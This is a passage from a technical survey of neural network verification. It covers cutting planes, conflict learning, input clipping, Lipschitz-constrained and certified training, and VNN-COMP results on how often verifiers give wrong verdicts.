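A cutting plane is an inequality that every solution of the mixed-integer program satisfies but some solutions of the relaxed program don't. One example is y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + 1, derived in the last section from the convex hull of both neurons. It excludes the point where x = (1, 0) and both neurons return 1.5. Adding it lowers the first bound in the running example from 3 to 2, so no split is needed.

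Mixed-integer solvers are good at finding such inequalities, which can link neurons in any layers and include the binary variables. GCP-CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, therefore runs a commercial solver with its branching turned off to generate cuts. Meanwhile, a graphics processor runs branch and bound and adds each new cut, with its own multiplier, as it arrives. The solver derives the cuts for the original problem, so they hold in every case.

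On the Base network, the cuts reduced the average time from 118 to 4 seconds, the average number of branches from 208,018 to 2,581, and the timeouts from three to none. Most of the time saved comes from the three properties that had timed out. Each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, so these three contribute 108 seconds to the 118-second average, and β-CROWN took about 10 seconds on average for the other 97. On Deep, where nothing had timed out, the average time fell from 5.7 to 3.9 seconds, but the average number of branches rose from 41 to 111.

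The harder oval21 benchmark has 30 properties, and an attack refuted three of them. The best tools in the 2021 competition proved 11. A mixed-integer solver that started from α-CROWN's neuron ranges proved 15, and GCP-CROWN proved 23 according to the paper's results table, or 22 according to its text.

### Learning from cases that fail

Solvers for satisfiability problems record why a case failed so that they don't repeat the work. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, applies this technique, called conflict-driven clause learning, to neural networks. One part of the tool chooses which neurons to set on or off. The other uses over-approximations to check whether a counterexample can still exist under those settings.

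In the running example, suppose the tool searches for an output above 2.5 and first tries the case with the first neuron on and the second off. The upper bound is 2, so this case contains no such output. With the second neuron off, the output is at most (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 whether the first neuron is on or off. The tool can therefore record that the second neuron must be on in any counterexample, and use this in all remaining cases without computing another bound.

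The record is useful because it leaves out the first neuron. A search tree never visits the same combination of settings twice, so a clause that lists every setting on the path would rule out nothing new. However, finding a smaller set of settings that still explains the failure can take extra computation.

A clause can also serve as a cutting plane. If a case fails with certain neurons on and others off, the sum of 1 − a over the first group and a over the second must be at least 1. In the example, this gives a2 ≥ 1. BICCOS, an extension of β-CROWN, derives cuts from failed cases. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) ran both on the same hardware in *Clip-and-Verify*. On the oval22 benchmark, BICCOS proved 25 properties and β-CROWN proved 20, but on CIFAR-100 image classifiers BICCOS proved only 121 compared with β-CROWN's 119.

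### Discarding parts of the input set

A bound that is too loose for the whole input set may prove the property on part of it. In the running example, f ≤ x1 + 2 shows that f is at most 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5. Only the quarter of the square with x1 ≥ 0.5 remains. There, each neuron's input is between −0.5 and 2, so its upper line is 0.8z + 0.4. Adding the two neurons' upper lines gives f ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, which completes the proof with two bounds instead of five.

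Zhou and colleagues call this step clipping and have added it to α,β-CROWN, the verifier that also includes β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. Their faster version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box to the smallest one that contains all the remaining points. For a single linear constraint, a short formula gives the new limits of each coordinate. The verifier then re-evaluates its stored linear bounds on the smaller box. On one network with up to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case, while recomputing the bounds from scratch took 10 seconds.

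Relaxed clipping uses a constraint only to shrink the input box, so it can lose information. Suppose x1 and x2 each range from −1 to 1 and the first neuron is on, which means x1 + x2 ≥ 0. The remaining inputs form a triangle, but the smallest box around it is still the whole square. For a later neuron that receives 2·x1 + x2, relaxed clipping therefore leaves the lower bound at −3. Complete clipping applies the constraint directly when it bounds each selected neuron. Since x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the later neuron's input is at least x1, which raises the lower bound to −1.

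The table shows the effect on three benchmarks that use input splitting. The method in the "relaxed" column clips after each split, so each half gets its own smaller box.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (stability of neural controllers) | 142.3 million cases, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
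| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Fewer cases don't always take less time. On lsnc, complete clipping removed 96% of the cases but cut the time by only 27%, and on nn4sys it was much slower than no clipping. The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, so the hardware may differ. Across the three benchmarks, clipping proved only one more property, which was on ACAS Xu.

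Clipping made more difference on three harder control problems, which require a proof of stability over a large range of states. The verifier solved all three with complete clipping, but didn't solve them within three days without clipping.

### The order of the cases

If a property is true, the verifier has to prove every case, so the order in which it checks them usually makes little difference. If the property is false, a good order can lead to a counterexample early.

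Oliva, the method in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper on exploration order, first examines the cases that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. It ranks cases by how far the bound is from proving the property and by how many neurons have already been split, because cases with more split neurons involve less approximation. In the small example from the first section, the two halves of the problem had bounds of −2 and −1.8. Oliva continued with the −2 half and found the counterexample with two fewer bound computations than the usual first-come, first-served order.

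A second version sometimes picks less promising cases, especially early on, in case the ranking is misleading. Across 690 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times as fast as existing tools on handwritten digits and up to 80 times as fast on CIFAR-10 images. It helped most on properties that turned out to be false.

GCP-CROWN instead starts with the cases closest to being proved. Its cuts improve over time, so it leaves the difficult cases until the cuts are stronger. Here, the order matters even when the property is true.

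*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents BMiner, a tool that tries to skip some cases. Along each path through the tree, the bounds generally improve until one of them proves the case. BMiner splits several neurons at once to jump ahead. If it lands on a proved case, it searches backwards for the earliest proved case on the path, which covers the most inputs. In the running example, jumping from the root to "both neurons on" would skip the undecided case in which the first neuron is on and the second has not been split.

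This depends on the bounds not getting worse along a path. They can get worse in α,β-CROWN because it optimises the slopes again for each case. In four of the five networks that Ren and colleagues checked, the bound never worsened on at least 97% of paths; in the fifth, it never worsened on 72%. BMiner reduced the average time by 17–30% on 500 problems. This gain is smaller than Oliva's best, but it is an average and does not depend on finding a counterexample.

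### Problems that still time out

Even the strongest combination that Zhou and colleagues tested, clipping with BICCOS, leaves many properties undecided. It proved 131 of the 168 properties that attacks had failed to refute on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, and 144 of 157 on TinyImageNet. For a small vision transformer, clipping with β-CROWN proved 61% of the properties, and attacks refuted none of the rest.

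Larger hidden layers make timeouts more likely. Zhou and colleagues tested two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same perturbation size. For the smaller one, which has 2,048 neurons in its second layer, the share of images verified came within 1.5 percentage points of the upper limit set by attacks. For the larger one, which has 8,192, the gap was 13.5 points.

Verifiers leave some properties undecided partly because each split settles only one of many unstable neurons. If every path needs 30 splits, the tree has about a billion final cases. Verifiers also normally compute the ranges of most hidden neurons only once, at the start, because updating them for every case takes too long. Later splits therefore don't tighten the triangles for those neurons. Clipping reduces this problem but does not remove it. Some of the undecided properties may also be false, with counterexamples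 that neither the attacks nor the verifier has found.

### From a yes-or-no answer to an output range

A verifier that only answers yes or no can still compute an output range. The search for the largest output tracks L, an output the network reaches, and U, an upper bound. At each step, the verifier checks whether the output is always at most t, the midpoint of L and U. If it proves this, U drops to t, and if it finds a counterexample, L rises to the output at that input.

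For the running example, we start with L = 1, since f(0.5, 0) = 1, and U = 4 from interval arithmetic. The verifier proves f ≤ 2.5, so U becomes 2.5. It then refutes f ≤ 1.75, for example with the input (1, 0), where f = 2, so L becomes 2. Next it proves f ≤ 2.25, so the maximum is between 2 and 2.25. Each answer at least halves the gap, so at most nine questions narrow it from 3 to below 0.01.

The same procedure applied to −f gives the smallest output, so a network with 784 output pixels needs 1,568 separate searches. The questions get harder as t approaches the true maximum, because deciding them requires tighter bounds. If the verifier times out, L and U remain valid, but the range is wider than it could be.

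Branch and bound can avoid these repeated runs. At any moment, the largest bound among the current cases is a valid upper bound on the output, and the algorithm in *Beta-CROWN* can stop once that bound is close enough to an output it has already found. Stopping early can still give better results than a tighter relaxation without splitting. On one classifier of handwritten digits, β-CROWN verified 70.5% of images in about 21 seconds each, while a semidefinite method verified 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image.

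## Lipschitz constants and networks trained to be certifiable

The methods in the previous sections bound the output for one input set at a time, and each new set needs a new computation. A Lipschitz constant instead limits how fast the output can change, so the same number can serve many input sets. Suppose that for all inputs x and x′

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

If a network f satisfies ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y, then every input within distance r of a reference input x0 gives an output within L·r of f(x0). The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L that satisfies this inequality, and any larger L gives a valid but looser bound. Because L only limits how far the output can move from f(x0), a verifier also has to evaluate f(x0).

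In the max norm, the running example has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The smaller box from the first section has centre (0.5, 0), where the output is 1, and radius 0.1, so the constant gives the interval [0.8, 1.2], which is the exact output range. The whole square has centre (0, 0), where the output is 0, and radius 1, so the constant gives [−2, 2]. This is wider than the true range, [0, 2], because the constant puts the same limit on decreases as on increases.

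The Lipschitz constant L can also show that a network passes the regression test l_a ≤ l_in from the first section. Two inputs in a box with sides of length l_in differ by at most l_in in the max norm, so no output range is wider than L·l_in. A network with L ≤ 1 therefore passes the test on every such box.

### Multiplying the layer norms

The Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their Lipschitz constants. ReLU has constant 1, and a linear layer's constant is the norm of its weight matrix. In the max norm, this is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. In the Euclidean norm, it is the largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

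Both layers of the running example have norm 2 in the max norm, so the product is 4, twice the true constant. The gradients in the four triangles are (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0). In the max norm, the output's fastest rate of change in each triangle is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The largest of these sums is 2, which is the true constant. The product would be correct only if both hidden neurons could change at their full rate together, but the first does so in the direction (1, 1) and the second in the direction (1, −1).

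Such errors can multiply with depth. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with controlled Lipschitz constants, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) say the product is typically far too pessimistic for ordinary networks.

In the Euclidean norm, however, the product of the layer norms is exact for the running example. Each layer has norm √2, so the product is 2, which is also the length of the longest gradient, (2, 0). The first layer is a reflection multiplied by √2, so it stretches every direction equally. Networks with exact or nearly exact bounds rely on layers of this kind.

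The usual power method for computing a matrix's largest singular value starts with some vector and repeatedly turns it towards the direction of greatest stretch, so its estimates approach the true value from below. For a matrix that stretches one axis by 2 and leaves the other unchanged, starting halfway between the axes gives estimates of 1.58 and then 1.96. Dividing by the first estimate instead of 2 would make a certified radius 26% too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the value from above, such as Gram iteration.

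### Tighter estimates

LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) uses semidefinite programming to account for how the neurons' changes combine. If a ReLU's input changes by p, its output changes by some q between 0 and p, so q(p − q) is never negative. LipSDP searches for the smallest L for which these inequalities, combined using nonnegative multipliers, prove that the network's output changes by at most L times as much as its input.

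Take the ramp R(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −1 to 0 and is flat elsewhere. Its constant is 1, but its two layers have Euclidean norm √2 each, so the product is 2. If x changes by p, both neurons' inputs change by p. Writing q1 and q2 for the changes in their outputs, we have

p² − (q1 − q2)² = 2·q1(p − q1) + 2·q2(p − q2) + (p − q1 − q2)².

Nothing on the right can be negative, so the output changes by at most p, which gives the exact constant.

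These constraints don't capture which neurons are on together. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but LipSDP gives 2 because it allows both neurons to change at their full rate simultaneously. The matrix in the semidefinite program also grows with the number of neurons, as in the semidefinite methods described earlier.

Another approach bounds the gradient on a particular input set. Bound propagation first finds which neurons stay on or off there. Each ReLU then contributes a factor d to the gradient, which is 1 if the neuron is always on, 0 if it is always off, and between 0 and 1 if it is unstable. For the running example, the gradient is (d1 + d2, d1 − d2). On the whole square both neurons are unstable, so the two entries lie in [0, 2] and [−1, 1], and the constant is at most 3. This bound is tighter than 4 but still above the exact value, because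 the intervals are again computed separately even though both entries depend on the same d1 and d2. With several outputs, the gradients form a matrix, the Jacobian, and in deeper networks the verifier multiplies matrices of intervals layer by layer. A 2022 method by Shi and colleagues replaces these intervals with linear bounds like CROWN's.

A verifier can compute the constant exactly by taking the largest gradient over all the linear regions that intersect the input set. For the LunarLander network in the earlier table, this requires checking 734 gradient matrices. LipMIP (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) uses a mixed-integer program to search for the largest gradient instead of listing the regions. The problem is NP-hard in general, so exact methods suit small networks.

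### Global and local constants

A global constant holds for all inputs, while a local one holds only on a given set. In the box of radius 0.1 around (−0.5, 0), both neurons of the running example are off, so the local constant is 0 and the output can't change. The global constant of 2 would still allow a change of 0.2 in either direction.

Local constants are more useful for certifying an existing network on a few input sets, because training may have left the network very steep in some distant region, which would raise the global constant but not the local ones. But the verifier has to compute a new local constant for every set, and each must hold on the whole set, not just near its centre. A global constant is more useful when a system needs a certificate for every new input, because the verifier computes it only once, before deployment.

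For a classifier, the certificate then needs only one evaluation of the network. If L is a global constant in the Euclidean norm, the label can't change within the radius

(highest score − second-highest score)/(√2·L).

The factor √2 is needed because the highest score can fall while the second-highest rises. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2 between its top two scores, but the gap vanished within a distance of about 0.07. For a network with L = 1, the certified radius was about 0.24, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.34. A large gap doesn't show that a classifier is robust unless we also know how fast the gap can shrink.

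### Layers with constant 1 by construction

Designers can avoid estimating L by building the network from layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value ensures this, but each layer then shrinks its input along directions with smaller singular values, which can make the overall bound loose. Orthogonal matrices, which represent rotations or reflections, avoid this shrinkage because they preserve all lengths.

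Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep weights orthogonal during training:

- A penalty in the loss can push each matrix W towards WᵀW = I, where I is the identity. This only brings W close to orthogonal, so it doesn't guarantee the constant.
- The layer can compute its weights from unrestricted parameters. For any square matrix θ, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal. With two neurons it is a rotation, and training can choose any angle.
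- The optimiser can move the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices, so that they never leave it.

The activation function also matters. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, but it outputs zero for all negative inputs. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but scaling both layers to norm 1 reduces the result to |x|/2. GroupSort avoids this loss by sorting the numbers within small groups, which preserves the norm of each group. It can sort x/√2 and −x/√2, and subtracting the smaller from the larger and dividing by √2 then gives exactly |x|. ReLU can also recover the full slope in a layer that adds its input back, since x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|.

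Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies parts of the input by each other and such products change faster as the input grows. Replacements with bounded constants exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the orthogonal matrices but replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some of the features to neighbouring positions in the image. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Their optimiser moves along the orthogonal matrices using a short approximation to the matrix exponential, and resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data. These changes made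 networks with up to two billion parameters feasible. But they train in low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

Training also has to widen the gap between scores, because a known Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself make the certificates large. One suitable loss is max(0, √2·L·ε − gap), where the gap is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. With L = 1 and ε = 108/255, the loss is positive until the gap reaches 0.60. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2022) constrains the encoder and decoder in a similar way, as a later section describes.

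### Training on the worst case

Certified training usually leaves the architecture unrestricted and changes the loss. Ordinary training minimises the loss at each training input, while robust training is meant to minimise the largest loss in a box around each input. Computing that largest loss exactly is too hard, so training uses a bound instead. Adversarial training uses a lower bound, the loss at an input found by an attack. Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses an upper bound, which it gets by bounding the network's output scores with interval arithmetic.

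Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2 at the training image. An attack reduces the lead to 0.5, and interval arithmetic proves only that the lead is at least −3. With the usual cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−lead)), the loss is 0.13 at the image, 0.47 at the attack's input and 3.05 for the interval bound. The true worst-case loss is between 0.47 and 3.05.

Adversarial training often makes networks hard to fool, but a verifier may still be unable to prove that they are robust. Training on interval bounds changes the network so that these bounds are tighter. Interval bounds are loose when several neurons depend on the same input and their effects cancel, as in the running example's smaller box. A loss based on these bounds therefore penalises weights that rely on such cancellation. The trained network is easier to certify, but it has fewer ways to fit the data, which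 may help to explain its lower ordinary accuracy.

Early IBP training was unstable unless the box grew slowly, over hundreds of passes through the data. Training with CROWN-IBP, the faster variant of CROWN from an earlier section, gradually switches to plain interval bounds as the box grows. Better initial weights and regularisation later shortened this schedule. *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) extends interval-based training to variational autoencoders.

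### The paradox of certified training

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that training with tighter linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with intervals. This is surprising because tighter bounds are closer to the true worst case, and so would seem to make a better training loss. Jovanović and colleagues studied this paradox of certified training and attribute it to the optimisation, because tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

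The CROWN rule from an earlier section can make a bound jump. In the running example, it sets the lower slopes to 1 and gives a lower bound of −2. If we subtract a tiny amount from each neuron's input, the negative side of its range becomes slightly longer than the positive side. The rule then sets the lower slopes to 0, and the lower bound jumps to 0. A gradient computed before the jump doesn't reflect it. Interval bounds don't jump, because they change continuously with the weights.

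After training a network with a loose bound, researchers typically certify it with a branch-and-bound verifier, which can prove properties that interval arithmetic can't.

### Mixing attacks and bounds

Later methods train on a loss between the attack's lower bound and the interval upper bound. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare several of them. The simplest, MTL-IBP, uses

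α·(interval loss) + (1 − α)·(attack loss),

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the two-class example gives a loss of 0.73.

SABR, another of these methods, uses an attack to choose the centre of a smaller box and applies interval arithmetic only to that box. Suppose an attack on the running example finds the maximum at (1, 0), and SABR uses a box of radius 0.2. SABR then moves the centre to (0.8, 0) to keep the box inside the square. Interval arithmetic on this box gives an upper bound of 2.4, much closer to the true maximum of 2 than the bound of 4 for the whole square.

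These losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, because the smaller box or the attack may miss the worst input. The certificates are still sound, because the verifier checks the full input set after training.

Melis and colleagues replace the attack loss with distillation, in which one network learns from another's predictions. They first train a teacher network adversarially. They then train a student network so that its class probabilities on attacked images match the teacher's on the clean images. A second term in the student's loss contains the usual interval loss. Matching the teacher's output scores gave certified accuracies up to 5.4 percentage points higher than matching its internal features.

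Comparisons between these methods depend heavily on tuning, because each can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues searched for the best trade-offs each method could achieve instead of comparing single settings. They found that many published settings were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than the original papers suggested, especially for larger boxes. No method was best throughout, though SABR generally did better where ordinary accuracy was high and MTL-IBP gave stronger certified results.

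### The price in accuracy

The table shows results that Hu and colleagues report for 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which it certifies the stated Euclidean radius. Some networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Artificial images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
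|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136M | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of Euclidean length 36/255 spread evenly over them alters each by only 0.65 on the 0–255 scale. At the largest radius, 108/255, each value changes by 1.95. A certificate at that radius therefore also covers nearly all of the max-norm box with ε = 2/255, a common test for interval-trained networks.

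The best network in the table classifies 92.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, a few points below ordinary classifiers, which can exceed 95%. It certifies far fewer, only 55.8%, at radius 108/255. The other 36.9% that it classifies correctly may still be robust at that radius, because the certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of label.

When trained without artificial images, the larger LipNeXt had higher ordinary accuracy than the smaller one but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small data set. More data helps, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

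The loss of accuracy is greater on ImageNet, which has many more classes. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, which has 86 million parameters and was trained with artificial images, had already reached 40.7% certified accuracy. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt of the same size reached only 41.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, though the previous best certified accuracy in the comparison was 14.2%.

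### Regression

Kopetzki and Günnemann build their regression test directly into the loss:

loss = prediction error + max(0, largest l_a − l_in).

The second term is a penalty that is zero if no output range is wider than the input range and otherwise grows with the excess. The output ranges are computed with zonotopes, and training can reduce them because each step of the calculation has a gradient. If the zonotopes over-approximate the reachable set, a penalty of zero proves that the network passes the test on that training box, but not on other boxes, whereas a global Lipschitz constant of 1 would cover them all.

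In the running example's smaller box, the output range is 0.4 and the input range is 0.2, so the penalty is 0.2. Halving the output weights removes the penalty, but it also halves every prediction. If the data follow the original function, the prediction at (1, 0) falls from 2, the correct value, to 1.

This penalty raised the test errors on both regression data sets, as reported in the first section. Adding it later, to a normally trained model, gave the same errors as using it from the start. However, classifiers of clothing images reached 92% accuracy with a similar loss that penalises unproven labels, compared with 91% with ordinary training. Flattening a regression model's output changes its predictions, but a classifier's scores can often change without affecting its labels.

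## What verifiers manage in practice, and how far their verdicts can be trusted

The results quoted so far come from separate papers, each with its own networks, time limits and machines. VNN-COMP runs many tools on the same problems, which makes it easier to see what they can and can't decide. The tools often disagree, which also exposes some of their mistakes.

### How the competition works

The organisers use standard file formats, ONNX for neural networks and VNN-LIB for properties. Tool developers and outside researchers propose benchmarks, which are sets of related instances, and the participating teams vote on them. A benchmark with at least half the votes enters the regular track. Each team picks one of three equally priced cloud machines. Two have a graphics processor, and the third has more processor cores instead.

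Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, within the six-hour total mentioned in the first section. The organisers adjust the limits for each tool's start-up time, and since 2025 they have given no bonus for speed. A correct verdict scores 10 points and a wrong one −150, so guessing "the property holds" raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. The best tool on each benchmark then gets 100 points, and the others get points in proportion to their scores.

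The ranking isn't a neutral measure of quality. Developers may tune their tools for each benchmark, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. Teams probably tend to propose problems that suit their own methods.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN won in 2025 with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4, as Kaulen and colleagues report. It won again in July 2026, with 2,344.0 of 2,400 points. Second place, with 2,278.6, went to a newcomer called Vibecheck. According to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected, its two developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the programming assistant Claude Code. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth.

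The table shows what α,β-CROWN achieved on six benchmarks in 2025. A limit marked "average" is the most time per instance that the six-hour total allows.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining useful life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 5.8 min (average) | 39 | 23 | 0 |
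| cgan | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 17 min (average) | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min (average) | 17 | 1 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN decided 64.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances in 2025 and 80.0% in 2026. Part of the increase may come from a different selection of images, since the number of refuted properties also rose, from 29 to 33.

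Of the competition's benchmarks, cgan comes closest to certifying a generative model. Its generator takes a distance and four random numbers and generates an image of what a car's camera would see with another vehicle at that distance. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats the two as one network and must prove that, for a small range of inputs, the estimate stays within a slightly wider range around the requested distance. Because there are only five inputs, input splitting works well even for networks with millions of parameters.

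A certificate for this property bounds the discriminator's estimate, not the pixels. If the generator drew the vehicle too far away and the discriminator misjudged it by the same amount, the property would still hold. On the 2026 edition's new set of 21 instances, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 8 and refuted 12, while the set-based tools CORA and NNV proved none.

A verifier can decide most instances in a benchmark while certifying few or none. On a traffic-sign benchmark in 2025, α,β-CROWN decided 43 of 45 instances, and all 43 were refutations.

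Refuting is also much easier than proving. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that entered in 2026, runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if they don't settle the question. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. It proved nothing on CIFAR-100, which was to be expected because that benchmark excludes every image that plain CROWN could certify. This filtering also makes the undecided share on CIFAR-100 larger than it would be for randomly chosen images.

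### Network size and difficulty

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 2025, α,β-CROWN decided all 18 VGG16 instances but left 75 of the 200 vision transformer instances undecided, even though those transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters. The sizes of the input sets help to explain the difference. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons stable, while every transformer property allows all 3,072 colour values to change by 1/255.

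Other benchmarks combine a large network with a small input set, or the reverse. MetaRoom tests whether an image classifier keeps its label when a robot's camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tool decided all 100 instances in 2025. In the benchmark on remaining useful life, some inputs may change by up to 40%, but no more than 16 of them may change at once. The cersyve benchmark covers the entire range of states of a control system, which is feasible because the state has only two to six dimensions.

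Relusplitter, from George Mason University, shows more directly that size isn't the main difficulty. It rewrites a network so that the network computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. For example, in the smaller box from the first section, the first neuron of the running example receives z1 between 0.3 and 0.7 and is always on. Its output is therefore z1, which we can also write as

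ReLU(z1 − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − z1) + 0.5.

Both ReLUs in this expression are unstable. Rewriting both neurons this way raises the triangles' best upper bound from 1.2, which is exact, to 1.3, and gives the verifier four neurons to split instead of none. On the 2025 version of this benchmark, α,β-CROWN decided 77.7% of the instances, PyRAT 35.0% and nnenum 10.9%.

Verifiers can run out of time even on networks trained to be certifiable. In a 2026 benchmark of six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per test image and timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images. The table compares two of the networks, which classify CIFAR-10 images, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 2/255.

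| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The narrow network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one may be more robust. If the property held in every case that timed out, certified accuracy would be 72.6% for the narrow network and 74.6% for the wide one. Which network looks better therefore depends on the verifier's time limit.

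These networks are small by current standards. The transformers in the competition have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The smallest model in the original family of vision transformers has 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as these transformers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG16. LipNeXt, from the previous section, is also larger, with two billion parameters, but it can be certified only because its designers built it from layers with Lipschitz constant 1.

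### How often the verdicts are wrong

Running the network can confirm a counterexample but not a claimed proof, so a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample to the same property. A tool could falsely claim to have proved the hardest properties for years without losing points.

Two benchmarks address this by including properties whose truth is known in advance. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks, using a construction similar to the one in the section on linear regions. Three tools solved all 100 instances in 2025. SoundnessBench uses networks with counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. All 50 of its properties in 2025 were false, so any claimed proof indicates a bug.

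On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN refuted all 50 properties, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proved and CORA 18. The official scoring still gave these tools 10 points for each false proof. Kaulen and colleagues had found that the same counterexample can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, so that it violates the property on one machine but satisfies it on another. They therefore published a second set of results, in which a counterexample may miss the required violation by up to one millionth. In these results, NeuralSAT has 12 more wrong verdicts and CORA 18 more, matching their numbers of false proofs on SoundnessBench.

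SobolBox, a tool from IIT Gandhinagar, relies on testing. It samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs by local search, and reports that a property holds if the resulting range contains no violation. This range is an under-approximation, so it can miss violations, and the tool's developer calls such verdicts unsound. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, α,β-CROWN proved 433 properties in 2025 and refuted the other 647. SobolBox reported that at least 795 held, so at least 362 of those verdicts were false.

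Where violations are easy to find or don't exist, the same method does very well. SobolBox got every instance right on two benchmarks that year. It received as many points as tools that had computed sound bounds, because the competition scores only the verdict, whether guessed or proved.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules so that a counterexample's input must satisfy the input condition exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but other tools that claimed a proof aren't penalised. The organisers run every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. They concede that this makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle which verdict is right in borderline cases.

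The regular track in 2026 produced the following numbers of wrong verdicts, which include reported violations without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Wrong verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

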